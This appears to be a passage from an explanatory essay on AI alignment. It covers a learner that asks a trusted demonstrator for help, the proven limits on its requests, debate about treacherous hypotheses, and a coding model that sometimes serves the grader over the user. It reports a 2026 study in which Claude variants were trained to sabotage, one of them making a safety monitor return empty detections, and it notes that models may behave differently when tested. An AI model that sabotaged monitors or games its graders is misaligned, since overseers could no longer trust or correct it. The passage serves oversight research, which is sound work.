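Suppose three hypotheses have weights of 60%, 30% and 10%, and predict that the demonstrator will approve a payment with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1. With α = 0.01, the learner keeps all three. It approves with probability 0.1, refuses with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.8. If the demonstrator approves two such payments, the third hypothesis falls below the threshold. The learner then approves with probability 0.8, refuses with probability 0.1 and asks with probability 0.1.

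In Cohen and colleagues' toy example, the demonstrator chooses restaurant features for three clients of a travel agency. A client leaves if they can tell that the recommendations don't follow the right pattern. The learner starts with 531,441 hypotheses and α = 10^−14. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it queried the demonstrator an average of about 487 times per run, for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left.

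### What the bound costs

Let w be the prior weight of the true hypothesis and A the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that

expected sum of (probability of asking)³ ≤ A × (24/w + 12) / α³

The sum is finite over an unlimited number of steps, so requests for help must become rare. The true hypothesis also provably stays among those the learner keeps, at every step, with probability at least 1 − α/w. As long as it does, the learner never gives an action of its own a higher probability than the demonstrator would.

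To make that likely, α has to be well below w. If α is always one tenth of w, the limit on requests grows in proportion to 1/w⁴, so halving w multiplies it by about 16. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, the limit is about 4.8 trillion. For the restaurant example it is about 2 × 10^50, but the learner made only 487 requests. The learner can evidently do far better than the proof guarantees, and Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better rate is possible.

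Another theorem limits the probability of any disaster that the demonstrator would almost never cause. It requires an environment that responds to an action the same way whoever chose it. The limit is useful in principle because it doesn't assume a maximum amount of harm, but in practice it is extremely weak. With the same two actions, w and α, it falls below 100% for a single step only if the demonstrator's probability of causing the disaster is below about 10^−7,300 (taking the logarithms in the formula as natural).

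All the theorems also need the true hypothesis to be on the list, which Cohen and colleagues call infeasible in many real settings. A researcher has to estimate w to choose α, and Cohen and colleagues can offer no general advice on how to estimate it.

### Objections to asking for help

The discussion beneath *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the post that announced the result, focused on how often the learner would have to ask. Suppose there are N hypotheses, each with weight w = 1/N, and each false one makes a wrong prediction on a different task. On each of these tasks, one hypothesis's prediction differs from the rest, and the learner can't tell which prediction is right. It has to ask nearly N times, eliminating one hypothesis each time. The number of requests therefore grows at least in proportion to 1/w, whereas the halving algorithm's mistakes grow only with the logarithm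 of N. For a hypothesis as complicated as a full account of a person, 1/w could be astronomically large.

A co-author replied that real hypotheses would rarely be arranged so inconveniently. Most wrong hypotheses disagree with the true one early on, so each of the first requests should eliminate a large share of them. The problem arises only when the remaining hypotheses can all predict well but deviate at different times. The number of requests then depends on how much weight these treacherous hypotheses have relative to the true one.

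Another participant sketched an algorithm that makes this precise for two actions and a demonstrator who never acts randomly. Assume that treacherous hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most ε and that the true one has at least δ. The learner acts when one action leads the other by more than ε in total weight, or when every remaining hypothesis agrees, and otherwise asks. At first, each request removes about half of the remaining weight. Later, each removes at least one hypothesis with a weight of at least δ. The total is of order

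log(1/ε) + ε/δ

With ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.00001, that is on the order of 100 requests instead of 100,000.

The participants disagreed about whether ε/δ is small in practice, and neither side had a way to measure it. If a treacherous hypothesis takes 100 fewer bits to describe than the true one, adding filler to it gives about 2^100 treacherous variants that are all still simpler than the true one. The author thought a treacherous hypothesis should need extra bits, since it has to compute the right answer and also determine when to depart from it. The critic replied that a short program can generate a much longer one, so the right answer may be harder to describe on its own than the process that finds it.

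Another objection was that training by gradient descent produces a single neural network instead of a weighted list of hypotheses. Developers could train several networks from different starting points and ask for help when the networks' outputs differ. But networks trained the same way tend to make the same mistakes, so they might all deviate together.

Cohen and colleagues' learner can safely ask the demonstrator what to do because the demonstrator is trusted, but a researcher cannot safely let a trained model choose when that model is the possible danger. The researcher could still use the same rule to decide when to intervene, by holding back any action on which the leading hypotheses disagree until a person has checked it. In the payment example, a person would check what the model does when it first gets access, however good its record. This works only if the researcher has thought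 of the theft hypothesis and given it enough weight to trigger the check.

### Objectives that depend on the situation

A model may also have an if-else mixture of goals. Suppose a coding model sides with the grader 90% of the time when it fixes bugs and 10% of the time when it writes new features. If an observer tests it on 50 conflicts of each kind and pools the results, the model will side with the grader about 50 times. "Indifferent" then has a log loss of 69, compared with 120 for both "serves the user" and "serves the grader", so it gets almost all the weight. If 90 of the 100 conflicts involve bugs instead, "serves the grader" gets the most weight, even though only the mix of tasks has changed.

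The hypothesis that the model optimises for the grader on bugs and for the user on features has a log loss of only 33 on the evenly split tasks. Including it raises the regret limit only slightly if the observer knows which distinctions matter. If any of the three original hypotheses can hold in each of eight contexts, there are 6,561 combinations, and the regret limit is 8.8 nats. But ten yes-or-no properties of a task define 1,024 contexts, which raises the limit to 1,125 nats. However low the regret is, the observer can't use tests in some contexts to learn about the others unless the hypotheses link them.

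Trained models can show this kind of dependence. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work inside Anthropic. When asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, one of them made the monitor's detection functions return empty results. On most tests unrelated to Anthropic, the saboteurs did no more damage than harmless versions. On ordinary users' coding tasks, the two that had learned from examples of subtler sabotage committed blatant sabotage less than 1% of the time. The researchers conclude that the saboteurs would be hard to recognise without data from the right setting.

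They then tested whether an audit could identify the sabotaging models. An automated agent produced about 2,100 transcripts for each of five models, two of which were harmless. A human auditor read the most suspicious transcripts and classified all five models correctly within two hours. The agent's own summaries and average scores exposed only one of the three sabotaging models. It had recorded clear examples of sabotage by the other two, but these were hard to notice among thousands of transcripts in which even the harmless models sometimes behaved strangely. Averaging over situations hid the evidence, as in the coding example. The audit may also have been easier than a real one, because nobody had trained the models to hide their sabotage.

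One model can also play several roles. Language models learn to imitate many kinds of speaker before developers train them to act as an assistant. Anthropic suggests that these roles may share knowledge without sharing objectives. When the researchers had the model from the auditing game write the user's side of a conversation, the "user" was less secretive than the assistant and eventually asked a question that bore directly on the hidden objective. A finding about the assistant may therefore not hold when the same model plays another role.

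The most practical response is to test the model on a random sample of the work it will do in real use. If it sabotages none of 3,000 sampled tasks, a researcher can say, without knowing its objective, with 95% confidence that it sabotages fewer than one in 1,000 tasks of that kind. This assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, which it may not do if it recognises the tests. A model that handles ten million tasks could still sabotage thousands of them within that limit. The researcher would also have to sample again whenever the model got new tools or a new kind of user.
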